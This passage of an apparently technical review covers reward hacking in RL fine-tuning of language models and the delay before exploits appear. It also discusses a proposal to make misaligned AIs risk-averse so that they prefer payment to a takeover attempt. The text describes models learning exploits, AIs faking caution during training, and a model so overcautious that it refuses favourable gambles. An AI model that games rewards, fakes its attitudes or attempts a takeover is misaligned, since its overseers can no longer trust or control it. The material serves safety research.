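A concave function can weaken the incentive to exploit a flaw. With exponential utility at β = −1, a rise in return from 5 to 6 adds only 1/148 as much utility as a rise from 0 to 1. But the incentive never reaches zero, so an exploit that reliably gives the highest return is still the best policy at any β.

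If an honest answer earns 0 and the exploit always earns 1, the agent learns the exploit just as it learns to succeed in the example with a single success probability. A cautious agent learns slowly at first and speeds up late, so it can go a long time rarely using the exploit and then abruptly start using it often. An optimiser such as Adam would shorten the delay.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a related transformation on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on human preferences scores each answer. They replaced the score r with

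1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the score of an answer to the same prompt from the model before reinforcement learning. This function, a sigmoid, is bounded between 0 and 1. It is concave for answers that score above the reference and convex for those below it, so it resembles a risk-averse utility only in the upper range. Five points above the reference, its slope is 1/38 of its slope at the reference.

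In their main test, they trained three versions of a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO, each for one pass through the data. A separate model compared each version's answers with those of the starting model, adjusting for length. The version trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons, the one trained on sigmoid scores won 70.8%, and the one trained on scores rescaled linearly between the lowest and highest seen so far won 67.0%.

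After one pass, linear rescaling and the sigmoid looked about equally effective. During a second pass, the win rate under linear rescaling declined, while the win rate under the sigmoid stayed high. An evaluator who stopped after the first pass would have missed the difference. Fu and colleagues conclude that the sigmoid "delays the onset of reward hacking". Their PPO runs don't show whether it only delays hacking or prevents it, because some of the sigmoid models were still stable when training ended.

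Some GRPO runs showed late hacking despite the sigmoid. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the raw reward kept rising between steps 1,700 and 4,200 while the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52. With the sigmoid, reward and win rate diverged in the same way, though the win rate ended higher, near 0.62. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model showed milder late hacking both with and without the sigmoid.

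Fu and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid helps less under GRPO because much of its benefit comes from stabilising the learned value estimates, which GRPO doesn't use. GRPO's reward scaling may also matter. If two answers score 5 and 6 points above the reference, the sigmoid reduces the difference between them from 1 to 0.004. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so if these two answers are the whole group, their weights are +1 and −1 with or without the sigmoid. When all the answers to a prompt score far above the reference, this division largely undoes the flattening meant to discourage exploitation.

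A bounded reward can give lasting protection if another part of the objective is not scaled down with it. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Fu and colleagues set its strength at 0.005 in their main experiments. Suppose an honest answer scores 3 points above the reference and an exploit scores 10. The exploit's advantage is 7 points in raw reward but only 0.047 after the sigmoid. With this penalty, the best policy under the sigmoid uses the exploit in less than half of its answers if the starting model used it in fewer than about one in 13,000. Under the raw reward, the best policy uses the exploit almost every time, for practically any starting frequency.

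Uncertainty about whether an exploit will work can also deter a cautious agent permanently. Suppose honesty earns 1, a successful exploit earns 2 and a detected one earns 0. A risk-neutral agent exploits whenever the chance of detection is below 50%, while a cautious agent with β = −1 does so only below 27%. If the true chance stays at 40% throughout training, the cautious agent's best policy is to remain honest.

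#### How long an exploit can stay hidden

A low exploit rate early in training is often a poor predictor of the final rate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often models exploited visible tests on a standard set of programming problems. One 8-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 0.03 before reinforcement learning to 0.17 afterwards.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) planted an arbitrary exploit to study the delay before a model adopts one. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote short stories and received a hidden bonus for using a particular word. A word that appeared in 7.81% of stories before training appeared in half of them by step 11, while a word that started at 0.31% took 45 steps to reach the same level. The rarest word, "Tuesday", started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

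Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits take longer to learn but are not safe. The experiment supports this only for exploits that appear in at least about one in 640 answers, which is often enough to turn up several times in a short run. A model can't learn an exploit from experience if it never samples it, so one that occurs once in a billion answers may well go unlearned in a run of 12,800.

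In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and noted when at least half of a model's answers became hacks. Some models that started with a higher hacking rate reached this point later, so the starting rate alone doesn't determine the delay. Sampling more answers per problem or ordering problems from easy to hard could make it happen earlier. Choosing the order with a simulator delayed it by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders, although the loophole was still there.

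### Checks for temporary safety

Comparing agents at equal return, rather than after the same number of steps, helps to detect a slow learner. If the cautious agent does less harm than the neutral agent did at the same level of competence, slow learning can't easily explain the difference. Where agents inflate their return by exploiting the reward function, the comparison should use a trusted score, such as the complete tests in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues.

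Comparing agents at equal return can miss real caution. In the windy cliff example, the cautious agent's return stays at −14. The neutral agent had that return only before it switched routes, when it was also taking the detour, so the comparison shows no difference. Because the agents' final routes differ, this check can't replace a test at the end of training.

Evaluators commonly train a Q-learning agent with random actions and then test it without them to see whether exploration caused its accidents. The same test doesn't show whether exploration caused a SARSA agent's caution, because the agent's stored values still include the penalties from past random actions. At episode 7,000 of the cliff example, an agent with such values would keep taking the detour even if it stopped slipping.

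The evaluator therefore also has to update the values under the new, less random behaviour and make sure the agent revisits the edge. In the deterministic version, the cautious agent's value for the edge rises to −10 and it changes route, but with wind it stays on the detour. A Q-learning agent with the same β is another control, because its targets assume the best next action. If it also learns to avoid the edge, the danger is probably in the environment.

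Training past the point where the intended score plateaus tests for exploits that appear late. In another experiment by Prime Intellect, the model earned reward for following visible instructions, plus a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers by step 77 when the visible score could still improve gradually on seven checks. It reached that level by step 47 when the only visible check was so easy that the model always passed it, and by step 38 when the model had to pass every check at once and almost never did. An exploit may therefore start to spread when the intended score plateaus. In the run by Beigi and colleagues, sustained hacking began about 60 steps after the true score peaked, so stopping training at the peak would have missed it.

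One run per agent is not enough for this test. Deng and colleagues found that the median onset of hacking differed by about 24% on average between two sets of five runs of the same recipe. If a cautious agent starts hacking 20% later than a neutral one in a single run, the difference may be due to chance.

No fixed amount of extra training can rule out later exploits, so evaluators would like to predict them. Beigi and colleagues scored checkpoints on questions about exploits. Among checkpoints where the model hacked in less than 5% of its answers, those with high scores averaged a hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, while those with low scores averaged 5%. EleutherAI estimated the probability of rare exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that made them more likely. Early estimates were too low by factors of up to about 100,000, but their trend predicted which exploits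 would become common. EleutherAI calls this result inconclusive because the experiment used supervised training and mostly tested whether the method could distinguish models trained on exploits from models that were not.

Temporary safety may be enough if training will stop when the transformed reward plateaus, which Fu and colleagues recommend using as a signal to stop. Any finding of safety then applies only to that checkpoint, and further training can undo that safety quickly. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already hacking its reward and trained it on the correct reward for 80 steps, which cut its hacking rate from 40% to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

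## Training AI systems to avoid risk as a safety measure

Lasting caution could make an AI safer even if it had the wrong goals. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources, such as money or computing power, less than the last. An AI trained this way might still be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, but it would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt to take over the world. This caution about the AI's own resources is different from caution about the reward used in training.

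### The argument for cautious AI

Thornley and MacAskill give the example of a choice between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. An agent with a square-root utility takes the $40, because its utility is √40, or about 6.3, while the gamble's average utility is √100/2 = 5.

Thornley and MacAskill recommend a different function, 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Apart from constants that don't affect any choice, this is exponential utility with β = −0.01. An agent with this utility values the gamble at $38, so it also takes the $40.

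The two cautious agents would require very different payments to forgo a takeover attempt. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of winning resources worth W and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. The square-root agent refuses any sure payment below W/4. The exponential agent's utility can never exceed 1, so the attempt's expected utility is at most 0.5, and the agent prefers a sure $70 however large W is. An AI that takes the $40 may therefore still be far too expensive to pay off.

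In practice the AI may doubt that it will be paid. If it expects payment with probability p and a successful takeover with probability q, the payment has to exceed

100 · log(p/(p − q))

dollars. With p = 51% and q = 50%, this comes to about $393. With p = 90%, it falls to $81. If the AI discounts future income by 10% a year, $393 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

The argument has four main premises:

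1. The AI can use money or computing power to advance its goals, whatever they are.
2. Training can give the AI a suitable degree of caution about resources.
3. The caution carries over from the small prizes that trainers can offer to the enormous prize of a takeover.
4. The AI thinks that it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in a takeover.

The first premise is plausible for most goals, but a payment is worth little to an AI whose main goal is something its developers won't let it buy.

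The second leaves a wide margin for error. At β = −0.000001, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the payment in the first example would still be only about $3.9 million. However, too much caution can lead the AI to steal. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates at β = −0.01 but steals at β = −0.1.

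Thornley and MacAskill accept that the fourth premise fails for an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of success. They hope developers could first pay less powerful AIs to reveal their goals and help with safety research. The third premise is an empirical question, and the experiments below test a small version of it.

### Objections and replies

An AI that turns down good risks might not be very useful. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be cautious only about its own resources. They compare it to a hedge fund trader, who may be careful with personal savings but takes risks with the fund's money because the bonus scheme rewards those risks. They add that diminishing utility describes choices between gambles, and does not imply that an AI would work less hard for its thousandth dollar than for its first.

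Paying an AI is harder when people can't easily check its work, as with safety research, because the AI could earn the payment with work that only looks good. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can judge the work. If the AI had to wait five years, the $393 payment would rise to about $633. The AI would still have to trust that someone will eventually judge the work correctly and pay.

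A sophisticated AI might also reason its way out of caution. People often argue that it makes little sense to refuse a favourable gamble if one will face many like it. This argument applies to the square-root agent, which refuses one $100 coin flip in favour of $40 but values 100 independent flips at about $4,987, so it prefers them to a sure $4,000. The exponential agent values the 100 flips at about $3,799, exactly 100 times its value for one, so it still takes the sure $4,000. Thornley and MacAskill add that exponential preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody can exploit an agent with these preferences through a series of trades. This removes one reason for an AI to abandon its caution, but it gives the AI no particular reason to stay cautious, because risk-neutral preferences satisfy the same axioms.

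Caution could also deprive developers of an early warning. Some critics would rather have a misaligned AI attempt a takeover while it is still weak, because a failed attempt would be striking evidence of danger. A cautious AI might wait until it was likely to succeed. Thornley replies that a risk-neutral AI will attempt a takeover only if it has some chance of success, so relying on this warning means accepting the risk that the takeover succeeds. Developers could instead give a cautious AI a small sum to spend freely and see what it buys. This seems a much safer way to discover misalignment, but the public might find an odd purchase easier to dismiss than a failed takeover.

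An AI that already had long-term goals might fake caution during training. Thornley and MacAskill argue that caution is simple enough for an AI to learn before it is capable of such deception. They cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on just 32 examples. The model then made risk-averse choices and described itself as risk-averse. This shows that training can shift a model's risk preference quickly, but because GPT-4o was already fully trained, it doesn't show that developers could instil caution before a model becomes capable of deception.

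### Cautious training and cautious choices

Training with a risk-averse objective doesn't necessarily produce a model that prefers safe gambles. Suppose a trainer offers a model the choice between $40 and the coin flip, and gives a reward of 1 for choosing the option with the higher average payout. Choosing the flip always earns this reward, however the coin lands, so it is the best policy at every β, even when the objective is extremely risk-averse.

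Ordinary training on average reward will just as easily teach the model to avoid risk if the trainer gives a reward of 1 for choosing the $40.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts CVaR, a risk-averse objective, to reinforcement learning from human feedback in order to make the worst outputs of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J less harmful. The resulting models did better than conventionally trained ones, both on negative or toxic prompts and over all prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that lets the user choose the level of caution when running it. Neither aim requires the model to prefer a guaranteed sum of money to a gamble.

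Thornley and MacAskill propose a way to teach caution about money with ordinary rewards. During training, the AI would receive real payments that depend on its reward. For an episode with a single reward r and no previous wealth, the payment in dollars is

P = −100 · log(1 − c · r)

where c is a positive constant small enough to keep the logarithm defined. Substituting P into the recommended utility function gives a utility of exactly c · r, so maximising average reward also maximises average utility. With c = 0.5, a reward of 1 comes with $69 and a reward of 1.8 with $230. An agent that maximises average reward prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 1.8 or 0. In dollars, it takes $69 over a gamble worth $115 on average.

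Because reward matches utility, an agent that cared only about reward and ignored the money would make the same choices as a cautious one, so good performance in training wouldn't show that the AI had become cautious about money. The method also can't teach caution when the return takes only two values, since every increasing utility function then ranks policies identically. Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the AI bet on its own success in such tasks, which would create more than two outcomes.

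### From small prizes to astronomical ones

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested whether caution learned with small prizes carries over to large ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on imaginary gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, telling it to treat the dollar figures as representing correspondingly large amounts of resources.

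In each test question, a "Cooperate" option had the highest average utility at β = −0.01, while a "Rebel" option had the highest average payout. The table shows how often the model chose to cooperate when the stakes were largest.

| Training method | Chose "Cooperate" |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | 70% |
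| Direct preference optimisation, on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity | 39% |

The effect also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. But even with the best methods, the model still chose the risky option about 30% of the time. If its choices were independent, it would cooperate five times in a row only 17% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

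A model can also do well on these questions without learning the intended utility function. In one medium-stakes question, the cautious option has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and the risky one has a 22% chance of the same loss. At β = −0.01, a loss that large outweighs any gain, so the rule "choose the smaller chance of loss" gives the right answer. A rule like this might prevent a takeover attempt, but it could make the model refuse gambles it should accept.

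Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, repeated three of the methods on newer models and added a new one. They wrote a first-person description of a cautious character that included "I am risk-averse, not timid". A teacher copy of the model had this description in its prompt. A student copy answered open-ended questions without the description and learned to give the words in its answers the same probabilities as the teacher did. The researchers tried 12 versions of the description. The table shows the percentage of cautious choices at the largest stakes, and its last column uses the version that did best on average across three levels of stakes.

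| Model | Before training | Supervised | Supervised with ties | Preference pairs | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41 | 69 | 46 | 41 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4 | 63 | 58 | 7 | 87 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 12 | 12 | 39 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 | 34 | 87 | 4 | 97 |

No method worked best on every model. Supervised fine-tuning reached 70% on Qwen3-8B but only 12% on Qwen3.8-27B. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but a good result on one model is clearly weak evidence about another.

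The model with the highest score, the character-trained Gemma-4-31B, was also far too cautious. It refused every gamble on 64 other questions where accepting a favourable gamble was correct. When it could choose how much of a budget to risk, it typically risked nothing, although the right share was usually about 13%. The teacher, with the description in its prompt, accepted all 64 gambles. The student apparently learned to avoid risk without learning when a risk is worth taking.

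Models could also become cautious with other people's money, which would weaken the reply about usefulness. The description limited caution to the models' own resources, but the best Gemma-4-12B student made the cautious choice with a user's money 57% of the time, up from 23% before training. On Gemma-4-31B, character training barely changed this figure, while supervised training with ties raised it from 21% to 81%.

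A model's stated attitude to risk can differ from its choices. The best character-trained Qwen3.8-27B agreed with 97% of statements expressing risk aversion, but made the cautious choice in only 31% of gambles at the largest stakes. After training with ties, Gemma-4-31B agreed with 53% of the statements, which is close to chance, but chose cautiously 87% of the time. Developers therefore need to test choices directly, preferably with real resources, since all these gambles were imaginary.

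### What is known about learning

Researchers have measured when a cautious preference appears during training. They have also checked whether it damages existing abilities, but not whether it slows later learning or survives later reward training.

In the experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, how soon models became more cautious depended on the model family. The Qwen models became more cautious early and then levelled off. The Gemma models changed little until they had generated more than about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 7% of the full run, and then improved sharply. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would have wrongly concluded that the method didn't work on Gemma. The opposite mistake is to conclude that training has worked when an agent looks safe only early on. Gemma's delay also complicates the claim that caution is quick to learn, which rests partly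 on 32 examples given to one model.

The training weighted each word by the difference between its log-probabilities under the teacher and the student. It used no task reward and no exponential function of a return, so the training itself was not risk-averse. The noisy gradients and slow early progress that exponential weights cause therefore don't explain the delay on Gemma.

Whether caution would survive later reward training is probably the most important open question for the proposal. Thornley and MacAskill warn that training for other abilities could reward different attitudes to risk and undermine the caution, which could happen whenever a riskier strategy earns more reward on average. They designed their payment scheme to avoid this by teaching caution and ability together, but they report no test of it. The experiment in which a model relearned reward hacking within 22 steps shows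 that further training can quickly undo a correction, though hacking may be easier to relearn than a general attitude to risk.

A direct test would be to train a cautious model and an otherwise identical neutral one on the same ordinary tasks, and give both the gamble questions at regular intervals. Some tasks should reward risky strategies and others safe ones. If caution faded only during training on tasks that reward risk, the rewards would be the likely cause. If it faded during training on all of them, the preference would be fragile even when the rewards don't conflict with it.

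The training seems to have largely preserved existing abilities. Dhoot and colleagues found that average scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose for three of the four models, but also for control models trained on other characters, so caution doesn't explain the gain.

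After character training, all four models more often preferred immediate rewards to later ones, which could affect the payment scheme. On Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33% to between 68% and 78%, depending on the description. A control trained on an unrelated character reached 53%, so the training method probably accounts for part of the increase. A short-sighted AI might be less inclined to plan a takeover, but it would also demand more for delayed payment. If it discounted future income by 50% a year instead of 10%, the $633 payment after five years would rise to about $3,000.

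Test scores don't show how well a cautious model learns new tasks. Even if its updates use ordinary rewards, its preference for avoiding risk might affect what it tries. If the best approach to a problem is risky, the model may try it less often and learn more slowly because it has fewer successes to learn from.
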